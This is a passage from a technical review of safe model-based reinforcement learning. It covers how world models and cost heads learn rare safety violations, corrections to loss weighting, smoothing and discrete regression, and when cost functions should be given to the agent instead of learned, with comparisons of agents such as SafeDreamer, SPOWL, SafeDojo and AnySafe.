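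Comparing the agent's predictions with what happens when it acts can partly correct these mistakes. One version of SafeDreamer's planner ranks the accepted plans by predicted reward minus a multiplier times predicted cost, and it sets the multiplier from the real cost of each episode. In the version that trains a policy in advance, the multiplier depends on imagined costs instead. If the cost head misses a hazard, the imagined cost stays under the budget, and the multiplier can fall to zero while the real robot keeps driving into the hazard.

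In 2021, *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* used real costs in another way. Its method, CAP, adds a penalty to the predicted cost wherever the learned dynamics are uncertain. After each episode, it updates the scale $\kappa$ of that penalty:

$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \kappa + \alpha\,(J_c - b)\big),$$

where $J_c$ is the real cost of the episode, $b$ is the budget and $\alpha$ is a step size. The penalty grows after an episode that exceeds the budget and shrinks after one that stays below it.

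Fixed scales worked less well. In a simulated running task with a speed limit and a car-racing task with camera images, a low scale led to violations and a high scale stopped the agent from learning the task. In 100 small grid worlds, agents with a fixed scale met the cost limit on average from the second episode, but individual agents kept violating it throughout training. Agents with an adaptive scale never violated it. In the running task, an average of 1.7 of the 100 training episodes broke the limit.

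Neither correction shows where the cost head is wrong. The real cost of an episode is a single number, so it can show that the agent is unsafe without identifying the hazard. SafeDreamer's multiplier has no effect on a hazard whose predicted cost is 0. CAP can avoid such a hazard, but only if the dynamics are uncertain there. When violations are rare, most episodes have a real cost of 0, and both corrections gradually weaken until the next violation.

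### A threshold set by the agent's own policy

Latyshev and colleagues replace the fixed budget in planning with thresholds taken from a safe policy, which SPOWL trains with a strict cost limit. SPOWL imagines several plans by following this policy and averages their predicted cost and reward. A sampled plan must have a predicted cost no higher than the average cost and a predicted reward no lower than the average reward. If no sampled plan meets both conditions, SPOWL keeps the policy's plans. Before acting, it compares the planned action with the policy's action and uses the planned one only if the critics rate it at least as good on both reward and cost.

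This largely solves the problem of small false costs. If the head adds 0.002 to every safe state, it adds the same amount to the policy's plans and to the sampled plans, so the comparison is unaffected. The threshold also changes as the policy and the critics improve.

Latyshev and colleagues compared this with fixed thresholds in the same agent. They tried thresholds of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 25 when a plan's cost included the critic's estimate of later costs. Low thresholds stopped the agent from exploring, and it learned almost nothing. Higher thresholds sharply increased violations. Early in training the policy was unsafe, so the critic's estimates were high and nearly all plans exceeded the threshold. Performance improved only once the estimates had fallen below it.

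When the cost covered only the three steps of the plan, the experiments used fixed thresholds of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The agent learned quickly, partly because the cost heads had seen few violations and underestimated costs. Staying safe required a very small threshold, which reduced the reward. A threshold of 1 allowed almost one violation every three steps, or about 70 in a 200-step episode. The adaptive threshold balanced reward and safety better than the fixed ones in both comparisons.

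SPOWL's full results show more of a trade-off between reward and cost than a clear safety gain over SafeDreamer. On level 2 of the Goal task, SPOWL earned a reward of 13.7 at a cost of 4.8, while SafeDreamer earned 5.2 at a cost of 0. On a button-pressing task, SPOWL earned 10.0 at a cost of 5.4, and SafeDreamer earned 0.1 at a cost of 0.3. The two agents differ in many other ways, so only the comparison within SPOWL isolates the effect of the threshold.

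The adaptive threshold does not correct for a hazard that the cost head misses. If the head predicts that a shortcut through a hazard is safe, the shortcut's predicted cost is no higher than that of the policy's plans and its predicted reward is higher, so it passes both tests. The critics learn from the same recorded costs, so they may also rate the action as safe. SPOWL's several cost heads help only if at least one of them has learned the hazard.

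## Which changes to training help a model learn rare costs?

Safeguards in the planner can't protect against a hazard that the cost head has never learned, so researchers have also changed how the head is trained. They have altered the loss, the sampling of training sequences, the labels, the form of the output and the data. Some of these changes have been tested only on rewards, and few tests on costs measured whether the cost head itself improved.

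| Change | Effect on training | Signal in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Weight violations in the loss | Each unsafe step counts several times | Costs |
| Resample sequences | Batches contain more sequences with a rare event | Rewards |
| Smooth the signal | One event spreads over neighbouring steps | Rewards |
| Discrete regression | The head predicts a distribution over bins | Rewards, though some agents use it for costs |
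| Graded costs | Safe steps near a hazard also carry information | Costs, together with other changes |
| Collect or simulate violations | The data contain more unsafe steps | Costs |
| Separate safety head | The cost predictor trains apart from the world model | Costs |

### Weighting violations in the loss

The simplest change multiplies the loss on unsafe steps by a constant $w$. At a base rate of 0.2%, learning to recognise danger can reduce a head's unweighted loss by at most 0.014 nats per step. With $w = 100$, the best constant prediction has a loss of 0.54 nats per step, so the possible reduction is almost 40 times as large. The weight also pushes SafeDreamer's encoder more strongly to record small hazards.

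Huang and colleagues tested different weights in the version of SafeDreamer that trains a policy in imagination, running it for 1 million steps on level 1 of the Goal task and 2 million on level 2. The weight changed how the agent's cost fell during training, and a higher weight seemed to help on both levels. They hypothesise that a higher weight offsets the imbalance between safe and unsafe steps, and they advise tuning it for each environment.

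Extra caution could explain the same result. This version of SafeDreamer raises its Lagrange multiplier when the imagined cost exceeds the budget. A weighted head overstates risk, so the multiplier rises and the policy stays farther from hazards, even if the head is no better at distinguishing safe from unsafe states. When Huang and colleagues instead lowered the cost limit in separate runs, the agent's cost moved closer to zero on both levels, and its reward tended to fall on level 1. A fair test of weighting would correct the head's scores first and then compare its missed violations and false alarms.

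### How to undo the weight

Written in terms of odds, the rule for the best weighted score $p$ at a true risk $\eta$ is

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = w\,\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

The weight multiplies the odds of a violation by $w$. This holds for both cross-entropy and squared error.

| True risk | Score with $w = 10$ | Score with $w = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 16.7% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% |
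| 50% | 91% | 99% |

Weighting ranks single states correctly, but it can reverse the order of plans. Suppose one plan has 15 steps with a risk of 0.2% each, and another has 14 steps with a risk of 0.01% each and one step with a risk of 50%. Their expected costs are 0.03 and 0.50. With $w = 100$, the head gives them total costs of 2.5 and 1.1, so a planner that minimizes cost would choose the second plan, which is far more dangerous.

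Solving the formula for the true risk gives the correction:

$$\eta = \frac{p}{p + w(1-p)}.$$

This turns 16.7% back into 0.2%. For a head that outputs log-odds, the correction is to subtract $\ln w$, which is 4.6 for $w = 100$. The correction keeps what the head has learned about which states are dangerous, but it magnifies small errors in high scores. With $w = 100$, scores of 0.99 and 0.98 correspond to risks of 50% and 33%.

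A planner that compares total predicted cost with a budget needs this correction. A safety filter doesn't need it if its designers choose the threshold after training. Setting the Lagrange multiplier from the cost of real episodes only partly replaces the correction. Shmueli and Shperberg point out that a multiplier set this way is unaffected when every predicted cost changes by the same factor. But weighting changes predicted costs by different factors. With $w = 100$, it multiplies a risk of 0.2% by about 83 and a risk of 50% by about 2.

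### Resampling sequences

Training can also oversample sequences that contain a violation. Lee and colleagues tried this for rewards, and it helped, though less than smoothing did. Unlike weighting, which directly changes only the cost loss, oversampling changes the training data for the whole world model, so the dynamics model also trains on more examples of the robot entering and leaving hazards.

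Selecting training sequences because they contain a violation can distort the learned dynamics if outcomes are partly random. Suppose a robot on a wet floor slips into a hazard in 10% of its attempts to brake. Slips will make up more than 10% of the braking attempts in the selected sequences, so the model will overestimate how often braking fails. Weighting the cost loss doesn't change the data used to learn the dynamics.

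Resampling is also harder to undo. Suppose 0.5% of sequences contain a violation and the sampler draws from that group half of the time. Those sequences then appear about 100 times as often as before, and the others about half as often. The safe steps just before a violation become more common too. If a kind of state occurs only in sequences with a violation, resampling doesn't change its odds of a violation. If it also occurs in safe sequences, its predicted odds rise, so no single factor can correct the predictions for both kinds of state.

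A more reliable method corrects the loss during training. It multiplies the loss on each sequence by the ratio of the sequence's original sampling probability to its new one, which is about 0.01 for sequences with a violation and 2 for the rest. The expected loss is then the same as with ordinary sampling, so minimizing it still gives a calibrated head. Nearly every batch contains violations, which makes training less noisy. But violations have the same total weight in the loss as they did originally, so this method doesn't train the model more strongly to predict them.

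*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot arm's policy inside a video world model, with one network that recognises success and another that predicts collisions. Few frames show success, so the success loss weights those frames by the ratio of unsuccessful to successful frames. The collision loss is unweighted, but the training data is balanced so that half of the trajectories contain a collision.

### Smoothing a rare signal over time

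Lee and colleagues change the labels. When an episode ends, DreamSmooth replaces each reward with a weighted average of the rewards around it:

$$\tilde r_t = \sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i\, r_{t+i}, \qquad \sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i = 1.$$

The weights $f_i$ form the kernel. Lee and colleagues tried a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of 3 steps, a uniform kernel covering 9 steps, and an exponential moving average, which uses only current and past rewards. The model trains only on the smoothed rewards. Because the weights add up to 1, smoothing moves reward between steps without changing the total, except near the ends of an episode.

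With the uniform kernel, a reward of 1 becomes 0.11 on each of nine steps. If the head predicts the whole pattern one step early, its total squared error is 0.025, compared with 0.111 for predicting nothing. With the original reward, predicting the event one step early gives an error of 2, and predicting nothing gives an error of 1. Smoothing therefore makes the mistimed prediction better than no prediction, though it also reduces the penalty for leaving the event out.

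Smoothing with only past rewards provably keeps the best policy the same if a reward that arrives $k$ steps late is multiplied by $1/\gamma^k$ to offset the discount. The smoothed reward then differs from the original by $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, where $\Phi$ is a function of the state. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that adding such a term does not change the best policy. The state has to include the recent history, because the smoothed reward depends on earlier rewards.

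This proof does not cover kernels that use future rewards, because the smoothed reward at a step then depends on what the agent does next, not only on the present and past. Lee and colleagues argue that each trajectory's total reward is still the same, so the best policy should be too. But a learned head must predict the future part from data collected by earlier policies, so it may predict a reward just before an event that the current policy won't cause.

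In Crafter, the Gaussian and uniform kernels made the agents play worse even though the reward predictions improved. Lee and colleagues compared three uniform kernels to find out why. The one that used only past rewards did best, followed by the symmetric one, and then the one that used only future rewards. Models trained with the symmetric and future-only kernels also predicted more false rewards, which supports their explanation that false alarms harmed the policy, although they plotted these predictions only for example episodes.

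Smoothing did not harm agents on standard control and Atari tasks, where rewards are easier to predict. It also helped two other model-based agents, TD-MPC and MBPO, on the Hand task. MBPO needed 100 recorded episodes from a trained agent to get started, and it then learned the first rotation only with smoothing.

### What smoothing would do to a hard safety limit

Lee and colleagues tested only rewards. For costs, the effect depends on how long a violation lasts and how the agent uses the score.

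If a collision costs 1 on a single step, smoothing with the 9-step uniform kernel lowers its peak cost to 0.11, so a safety filter with a threshold of 0.5 would never trigger. A 10-step hazard crossing is less affected. Its smoothed cost is 0.44 just before the robot enters, 0.56 on the first step inside and 1 in the middle, so the same filter would still stop the robot at the edge.

A planner that adds up costs can undercount a collision near the end of its horizon. With a past-only 9-step kernel, a collision on the last step of a 15-step plan adds 0.11 to the total, because the other eight shares fall after the plan ends. SafeDreamer's camera-task budget allows 0.03 per plan, so the planner would still reject the plan. The usual benchmark budget of 25 per episode allows 0.375 per plan, so the planner would accept it.

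Past-only smoothing also assigns costs to safe steps after a real collision. Once the robot has moved away, the next eight steps still have a total smoothed cost of 0.89, so every plan from there would exceed SafeDreamer's budget.

Smoothing also distorts the total cost of episodes that end with a violation. DreamSmooth pads each episode by repeating its first and last rewards, so a cost of 1 on the final step would total 1.67 after smoothing with the symmetric 9-step kernel.

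Labeling every step shortly before a violation as 1 makes more sense for a safety filter. Lipton and colleagues' fear model similarly predicts whether a catastrophe will happen within a set number of steps. With these labels, the scores still work with an ordinary threshold. But with a 9-step window, a single collision would add 9 to a planner's total cost, so the agent would need a separate head for its budget.

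### Discrete regression and its read-out

Huang and colleagues use discrete regression for SafeDreamer's cost critic because costs are sparse and unevenly distributed, which makes them hard to predict directly. Two-hot encoding splits each target between the two nearest bins on the symlog scale.

Two-hot targets keep rare, large costs from dominating training. If the prediction is 0, the gradient of the squared error is 25 times as large for a total cost of 25 as for a total cost of 1. With two-hot targets, the gradient on each of the network's outputs stays between −1 and 1 regardless of the size of the cost.

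The side effect comes from turning the probabilities back into a number. SafeDreamer calculates

$$v = \mathrm{symexp}\big(p^\top B\big), \qquad \mathrm{symexp}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\big(e^{|x|}-1\big),$$

where $p$ holds the bin probabilities and $B$ the bins' positions on the symlog scale. It averages on that scale first and converts the result afterwards. Suppose a state has a 1% chance of a total cost of 25 and otherwise no cost. The symlog of 25 is $\ln 26 = 3.26$, so the average is 0.0326, which converts back to 0.033. The true mean is 0.25.

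| Chance of the cost | Size of the cost | True mean | SafeDreamer's read-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| 1% | 25 | 0.25 | 0.033 |
| 10% | 25 | 2.5 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 25 | 12.5 | 4.1 |
| 100% | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Huang and colleagues don't discuss this bias. It follows from their formula if individual training targets vary this much, which they may not. The critic's targets combine up to 15 imagined steps with its own estimate of what comes later. If that estimate already averages over the possible outcomes, every target may be close to 0.25, and the read-out is then correct. The bias is most likely near a hazard, where only some imagined rollouts enter it. For a target to reach 25, a rollout would also have to end in a state with a high estimated future cost, such as a robot stuck inside a hazard.

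SafeDreamer builds on the 2023 version of DreamerV3. The 2024 version removes this bias by spacing the bins exponentially on the original scale and averaging their values directly, which would give 0.25 in the example. However, this makes the prediction sensitive to tiny probabilities on distant bins. The largest bin is about 485 million, so a stray probability of one in a billion there adds about 0.5 unless the matching negative bin cancels it. Costs are never negative and usually have a known maximum, so a designer can avoid this problem by placing the bins between 0 and that maximum.

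Latyshev and colleagues use discrete regression for both the cost heads and the cost critics in SPOWL. If SPOWL converts its predictions the same way SafeDreamer does, it underestimates the expected cost by about 30% when there is a small chance of a cost of 1.

A plain regression loss can be enough. Shmueli and Shperberg give the cost loss no extra weight and use the smooth-L1 loss, which is squared error for small errors and absolute error for large ones. Their agents still greatly reduced unit losses in StarCraft when cost had enough weight in policy training. However, the error size at which the loss switches forms matters. If it switches at 1, the best prediction for a rare cost of 1 is the mean, because the errors stay in the squared part. For a 1% chance of a cost of 10, the best prediction is only about 0.01, while the mean is 0.1.

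### Graded costs

A graded cost or margin measures how close a step is to a violation. Suppose a hazard has a radius of 20 cm and the label is the robot's distance from the hazard's edge, capped at 30 cm. If the robot passes 5 cm outside the hazard, moving 2 cm per step, the graded label is informative on about 43 steps, while a 0-or-1 cost is 0 on every step. A policy that never enters the hazard can therefore keep supplying useful examples.

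Roldan Sanchez and colleagues use such margins in their planner, and so does Younger. Both planners also differ from SafeDreamer in other ways, so their results do not show how much the graded labels helped.

Distance labels are easy to get in a simulator, but a real robot may have only a bumper that registers contact, and some violations, such as a spill, have no obvious distance to measure. *SafeDojo* labels record only whether contact happened, and the paper lists the missing contact force and obstacle distance as a limitation.

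Applying a budget to a graded cost also changes what the agent is allowed to do. If the cost is proportional to the depth inside a hazard, ten steps at a depth of 1 cm cost as much as one step at 10 cm, so an agent can commit many shallow violations within its budget. To keep the original limit, a designer can train the head on the distance and count a violation whenever the predicted distance is zero or less.

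Converting a predicted distance into a cost has to account for the head's uncertainty. Suppose the head predicts that the robot will stay 1 cm outside the hazard, and its error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The chance of a violation is then about 31%, but a cost that counts only predicted violations would be 0. To account for the uncertainty, the head can predict a range of distances instead of a single one, or the planner can require a larger gap.

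### A separate safety head

In SafeDreamer, the cost head and world model train together. *SafeDojo* trains its 1-million-parameter safety head separately, on stored latent states from a 14-billion-parameter video model. SafeDojo's policy is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Mootz and colleagues take the separation further with a safety encoder that learns its own latent state from images.

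The head in *SafeDojo* predicts the probability of contact at each step of an eight-action block from the actions and the latent state before the block. It therefore doesn't need the imagined states within the block, which may be wrong. On one task, adding those states raised the share of attempts that succeeded without a collision from 48% to 50%, but lowered overall success from 60% to 58%. With the imagined states alone, 36% of attempts succeeded without a collision. Errors still build up from block to block, because each new block starts from a state that the model predicted.

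*SafeDojo* computes a rollout's cost by averaging its 16 highest contact probabilities. Suppose a 240-step rollout has a probability of 0.9 on 16 steps and 0.01 on the others. The average over all steps is 0.07, but the average of the top 16 is 0.9, so a short dangerous stretch still gives a long rollout a high cost. If only three steps have a probability of 0.9, however, the cost falls to 0.18, below the budget of 0.2 that applies to the average over a group of rollouts. The cost also no longer estimates the number of violations, so meeting its budget doesn't show that the agent meets the original budget, as the paper notes.

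Removing the safety head lowered safe success on the test task from 48% to 38%. This is direct but weak evidence on costs, because even with 100 attempts per version, a gap of that size would appear by chance about 15% of the time. The starting value of the Lagrange multiplier had a larger effect. Safe success was 38% at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6.

Across 16 simulated tasks with obstacles close to the target objects, the full method succeeded safely in 53% of attempts, compared with 45% for the best earlier method. It still collided in about 27% of episodes, compared with 36% for the policy it started from. When the obstacles were further away, in arrangements not used for training, it did about as well as the best earlier method, with 49.6% safe success against 49.5%.

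The safety head's AUROC on held-out data was between 0.91 and 0.97, but the paper doesn't report recall or precision for collisions. The head stays fixed while the policy changes, so the policy can move towards actions whose danger the head underestimates.

### Collecting violations on purpose

Every other remedy depends on having some violations to learn from. The most direct way to get more is to let a robot or a simulated copy of it fail. In *FOSP*, Cao, Xin and colleagues (2025) pretrain a SafeDreamer-style agent on recorded data and then fine-tune it as it acts. Their standard dataset for each simulated task has 200 trajectories from a safe policy, 200 from an unsafe policy and 200 from a random one.

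One experiment varied the ratio of safe to unsafe data on level 2 of the Goal task, with five training runs for each setting. Agents trained mostly on safe data earned high rewards but often violated the constraint. Agents trained mostly on unsafe data became so cautious that they explored too little. More data of the same mixture made the agents better and safer, but added little to the gains during fine-tuning.

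Cao and colleagues attribute this to the model predicting costs poorly when its data are unbalanced. A change in the base rate could have the same effect even if the model learned well. Suppose 20% of the recorded steps are violations, but the trained robot would violate the constraint on only 0.2% of steps. The odds of a violation are 125 times higher in the data, so a perfectly trained head overstates the risk of ambiguous states just as a head with $w = 125$ would. The same correction works if the recorded violations look like the ones the robot would commit, which is doubtful when an unsafe policy produced them.

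Cao and colleagues also worked with a real robot arm that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The recorded data deliberately included some violations, which people labelled by hand. On three tasks with new obstacles or targets, fine-tuning the pretrained robot reduced its violation rate over 20 tests from 50% to 20%, 50% to 30% and 60% to 20%. The robot still violated the constraint in 40% to 45% of tests during fine-tuning, because it had to hit the new obstacles to learn about them.

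*SafeDojo* collects these failures in a simulator. For each group of four tasks, it uses 750 trajectories with collisions and 750 without, then trains the policy inside the world model, which causes no further collisions. SafeVLA, which learns by acting in the simulator, went through 4,282 unsafe trajectories for one group of tasks. To adapt to a real arm, *SafeDojo* adds 50 collision-free demonstrations per task. The arm then completed 70% of 50 attempts without a collision, compared with 36% for the best earlier method.

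*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, points out that simulating the cost of a constraint can't reveal real hazards that the constraint leaves out. For example, if the constraint covers only contact with boxes, the simulator won't record a violation no matter how often a robot training in it tips over an open bottle.

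## When should the cost function be given instead of learned?

A designer should give the agent a cost function when people can write the rule down and the world model predicts the quantities the rule uses. A hazard zone of known size meets both conditions, because the rule needs only the robot's distance from the zone's centre. Spilling sweets from a bag meets neither condition. A cost function that is given instead of learned needs no examples of violations, but it doesn't correct errors in the predicted motion.

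Several designs lie between a fully given cost and a fully learned one.

| Design | What people must supply | What can go wrong | Where rarity still matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule applied to predicted physical states | The rule, and data on the positions or speeds it uses | Small position errors at a hazard's edge, or a rule that leaves out a real danger | Motion during and after contact |
| Rule applied to decoded observations | The rule, and sensors that record its inputs | The decoder blurs or omits an input | Motion during and after contact |
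| Classifier trained on labels | A label for each recorded step | Missed violations and false alarms | The classifier needs enough violations to learn from |
| Constraint supplied at run time | An example of the state to avoid, and a measure of similarity | The measure ignores the difference that matters | The world model must have seen states like the example |

### A rule applied to predicted states

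If a model predicts the positions of the robot and the hazard, a given cost function returns 1 whenever the distance between them is within the hazard's radius. It works on the first imagined crossing, even if the robot has never entered a hazard.

Even when the cost function is given, the model may need rare data to predict motion. A hazard zone is only a marked area of floor, so a model trained on safe driving can predict a path through it. A vase is solid, and the robot incurs a cost for touching or moving it. The given cost function can detect the first touch from the positions alone, but the model needs recorded collisions to predict where the vase goes next.

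A latent world model doesn't predict positions directly, so the rule needs a decoder. On tasks with sensor readings, Huang and colleagues' SafeDreamer applies the rule to the decoder's reconstructed readings, with a budget of 0. On image tasks, it uses the learned cost head and a budget of 2.

Unlike the cost head, the decoder also learns about hazards from safe steps. But when a hazard's position is uncertain, a decoder trained on squared error predicts the average of the possible positions, which the rule can score as safe. Even a perfect rule can fail on states that the model predicts but that don't occur in the real environment.

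The two budgets suggest that giving the agent the cost rule allows a stricter limit, but the comparison isn't controlled. Sensor readings contain far fewer numbers for the model to predict than an image does. The planner also added 25 plans from a reward-seeking policy to its 500 random ones on sensor tasks, but added none on image tasks. The version of SafeDreamer that trains a policy in imagination could even use a budget of 0 on some image tasks, though it needed more data. A fair test would give the same agent the same sensor readings and change only the source of the cost.

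A learned cost head can be enough when violations are easy to produce. In a car-racing game seen from above, Huang and colleagues assigned a cost of 1 to every step on which a wheel skidded. DreamerV3, which ignores the cost, averaged a cost of 580.1 and a reward of 775.1 per episode. SafeDreamer reduced the cost to 0.04 with a reward of 763.1. A rule for skidding would need the forces on the wheels, which the image doesn't show directly. An agent that hasn't yet learned to avoid skids probably produces hundreds of examples, so this result is weak evidence about rare costs.

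### A separate classifier for an unknown constraint

Liu and colleagues studied the case where both the dynamics and the constraint are unknown and the robot receives only a 0-or-1 signal. Their design has three parts:

- An ensemble of four or five neural networks predicts the next state. Each network trains on 80% of the data.
- A classifier made of 400 small decision trees predicts whether a state is a violation. Safe and unsafe steps go into separate buffers, which lets the designers limit the ratio of safe to unsafe examples.
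- A planner samples 500 action sequences of 8 steps. At each step it uses the highest cost that the classifier gives to any network's predicted state, and it discards sequences that look unsafe.

Taking the highest cost across the networks protects against errors in the predicted motion, because one network predicting a crossing is enough to reject a plan. It doesn't protect against errors in the constraint, because the same classifier scores every network's prediction, and a hazard it has missed looks safe in all of them.

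The researchers compared this planner with two others that subtract a penalty for predicted violations from the reward. All three used the same kind of dynamics model and classifier. The table gives the number of violations in the first 10,000 training steps, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Discards unsafe plans | Penalty, repeated sampling | Penalty, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, Goal level 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
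| Point robot, Goal level 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car robot, Goal level 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car robot, Goal level 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

Liu and colleagues attribute their planner's advantage over repeated sampling to what happens near a hazard, where few sampled plans are safe. Suppose the planner keeps 12 plans, but only 5 of the sampled plans are safe. The penalty method fills the other 7 places with unsafe plans, which pull the average used for the next round towards the hazard. Liu and colleagues' planner keeps only the 5 safe plans.

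On the Point robot's level 1 task, the model-based agents converged after about 10,000 steps, half of them collected by a random policy. The model-free TRPO-Lagrangian needed 4 million steps, about 400 times as many, although the paper reports a 40-fold gain.

The agent stayed safe on the car's level 1 task even though the classifier had only 7 violations in 10,000 steps (0.07%) to learn from. The input probably helped, because Liu and colleagues replaced the simulated range readings with the relative coordinates of nearby objects, which left the classifier little more than a distance threshold to learn. A designer who knew the hazards' size could have written that threshold down. The experiment shows that a simple constraint can be learned from few violations when the state already contains the quantities it depends on. It doesn't show the same for a latent state computed from images, and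 the reported results don't include the classifier's miss rate.

### Failure classifiers on latent states

People can often recognise a failure even when no one can write a rule for it. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a failure classifier on a world model's latent states. They then trained a value function and a fallback policy on imagined rollouts, as in the wax experiment.

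The classifier outputs a score $\ell$, which is negative for failures. With a margin $\delta$, its loss is

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}} \max(0,\, \delta-\ell) + \frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{fail}} \max(0,\, \delta+\ell).$$

Like the wax classifier's loss, this gives both classes the same total weight, so an ideal classifier flags every state whose risk is above the base rate and gives a state with slightly raised risk the same score as a state where failure is certain. A safety filter can use these scores, but a planner can't add them up and compare the total with a cost budget.

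One experiment compared this approach with a given cost, using a simulated car that moved at constant speed and had to avoid a circular obstacle. One filter was given the car's exact state, its dynamics and the formula for the obstacle. The other learned everything from images, the car's heading and labels from the simulator. The error rates below are converted from the published results.

| Measure | Exact state, dynamics and rule | Learned from images and labels |
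|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states that the filter scored as safe | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| Safe states that the filter scored as unsafe | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Starting states from which the fallback stayed safe | 246 of 250 | 240 of 250 |

The learned filter did almost as well as the one given the exact rule. Both approximated their value functions with reinforcement learning, which is why even the filter with the exact rule made mistakes. The obstacle covered about a fifth of the area where the car drove, so violations were common in the training data.

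When Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model only on driving straight or turning left, the filter wrongly marked states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. Giving the cost function would not have prevented this, because the model had not learned how the car moves when it turns right.

They also tested a simulated robot arm that had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The arm could touch and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. The simulator counted a failure when a red block's angle was within 1 radian of the table. Here they trained the classifier together with the world model, and a tenth of each batch came from 200 human demonstrations, some of them unsafe. In 50 trials, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% and raised safe successes from 64% to 80%.

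The hardest test used a real robot arm and an open bag of sweets that it had to avoid spilling. No one had a formula for a spill or a simulator for the bag. Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 trajectories, including 150 deliberate spills, and labelled the images by hand. After training the world model, they trained the classifier on features from a general-purpose vision network. A policy that had learned from bad demonstrations spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, only one sweet fell out.

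The same filter worked with bags of other colours and with a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from stiffer bags of a different brand. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the vision network recognised the new bags as similar, but that the world model couldn't predict how they would move. They also point out that the world model needs some unsafe data before a filter can protect against a failure.

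Training the classifier after the world model lets a designer add a new type of failure without retraining the world model, although the designer still has to recompute the value function. But the classifier can't detect a hazard that the latent state leaves out. The researchers used each approach on a different task, so their results don't show which is better.

### A constraint supplied at run time

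Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, built a filter whose user chooses the constraint while the robot is running, by supplying an image of the state to avoid. It works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the user's image into a latent state.
2. A small network, the projector, maps this state and the robot's current state to vectors that are close together when the situations are similar in the way that matters for safety.
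3. If the similarity of the two vectors exceeds a threshold, the current state counts as a failure. Conformal calibration sets the threshold from pairs of images that people have labelled as similar.
4. The value function and the fallback policy take the constraint as an input. They train in imagination, with random images from the recorded data as constraints.

In a simulated driving task, an image of the car in the place to avoid specified what was forbidden. The training data were 4,000 random drives without failure labels. The drives didn't need to include violations, because any recorded position could be chosen as the forbidden one.

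Agrawal and colleagues compared *AnySafe* with a filter built for one fixed obstacle. Their precision figures imply that they count safe states as positives, so their false-positive rate is the share of unsafe states that a filter misses. The fixed filter missed 4.1%. *AnySafe* gave up some accuracy to be able to switch constraints, and missed 8.2% across 50 constraint images. Its fallback policy kept the car safe from 92.4% of the starting states, compared with 90.8% for the fixed filter. Without the projector, *AnySafe* missed 48% of unsafe states, so similarity in the raw latent space predicted danger poorly.

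Users can set how far away the robot must stay by changing the threshold. Calibrating it for distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, without retraining, produced average closest approaches of 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres. However, the calibration guarantee covers the similarity scores, while the running filter compares the value function with the threshold, so the guarantee applies to the filter only if the value function is accurate.

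Agrawal and colleagues used a real robot arm that swept sweets across a table to compare *AnySafe* with three fixed filters, each trained for a different forbidden region. When the image showed a place between two of these regions, only *AnySafe* detected the danger.

The method replaces violation labels with labels of similarity. The sweeping task needed 300 trajectories labelled with the objects' positions in the image, plus 4,000 labelled images for calibration. The choice of labels also determines which differences the projector preserves. A projector trained on positions would treat an upright cup and a spilled one as alike if they were in the same place. In the driving task, the projector discarded the car's heading, and a filter that received only projected states kept the car safe from just 50.4% of starting states.

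Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint must also resemble something in the world model's training data. An image can't specify a danger that the camera doesn't show, such as wax that is too hot but looks normal.

### What safety proofs assume about the cost

Proofs that an agent stays safe while learning often assume that the cost function is known and only the dynamics must be learned. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) make this assumption in the main analysis of *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, then explain what changes if the cost is learned.

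Their agent, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that is already safe. It tries a new action $a_t$ only if

$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c_\tau + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d,$$

where the sum is the cost so far, $d$ is the budget and $Q_c$ is a deliberately high estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. If the condition fails, the cautious policy takes over. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, SOOPER accepts an action whose discounted future cost is at most just under 4.

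The estimate $Q_c$ includes a penalty wherever the learned dynamics are uncertain. Under the proof's assumptions, the expected cost of every training episode stays within the budget with high probability.

If the cost is learned, Wendl and colleagues add three things. They assume that the cost function belongs to a class whose complexity a mathematical function called a kernel limits, as they already do for the dynamics. They require a calibrated cost model, which here means that the true cost lies within $\beta\sigma_c$ of the prediction $\mu_c$ for every state and action at once. And they replace the cost with the top of that range:

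$$\tilde c(s,a) = \mu_c(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma_c(s,a).$$

Suppose the model predicts a cost of 0.001 in a safe state, with $\sigma_c = 0.002$ and $\beta = 2$. The pessimistic cost is then 0.005. If it stays the same on every future step, the total with a discount of 0.99 is 0.5, so the agent needs a cost budget of at least 0.5 even when nothing is dangerous.

Suppose the model makes the same prediction for a hazard it has never learned, where the true cost is 1. The range ends at 0.005, so the calibration assumption is false and the guarantee no longer holds. The proof therefore excludes by assumption the case where the model confidently misses a hazard, which is the main danger when violations are rare.

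A 0-or-1 cost is a problem even when a designer specifies it, because the main proof, like the bound of Timor and colleagues, requires a cost with a finite Lipschitz constant. A graded cost can meet this condition.

In the experiments, SOOPER did learn its cost model with an ensemble of networks. It stayed within the cost limit throughout training on five simulated tasks. On a remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, it roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy without breaking the limit. The agent always had a safe policy to return to, so these results don't show how well the learned cost model would work without one.

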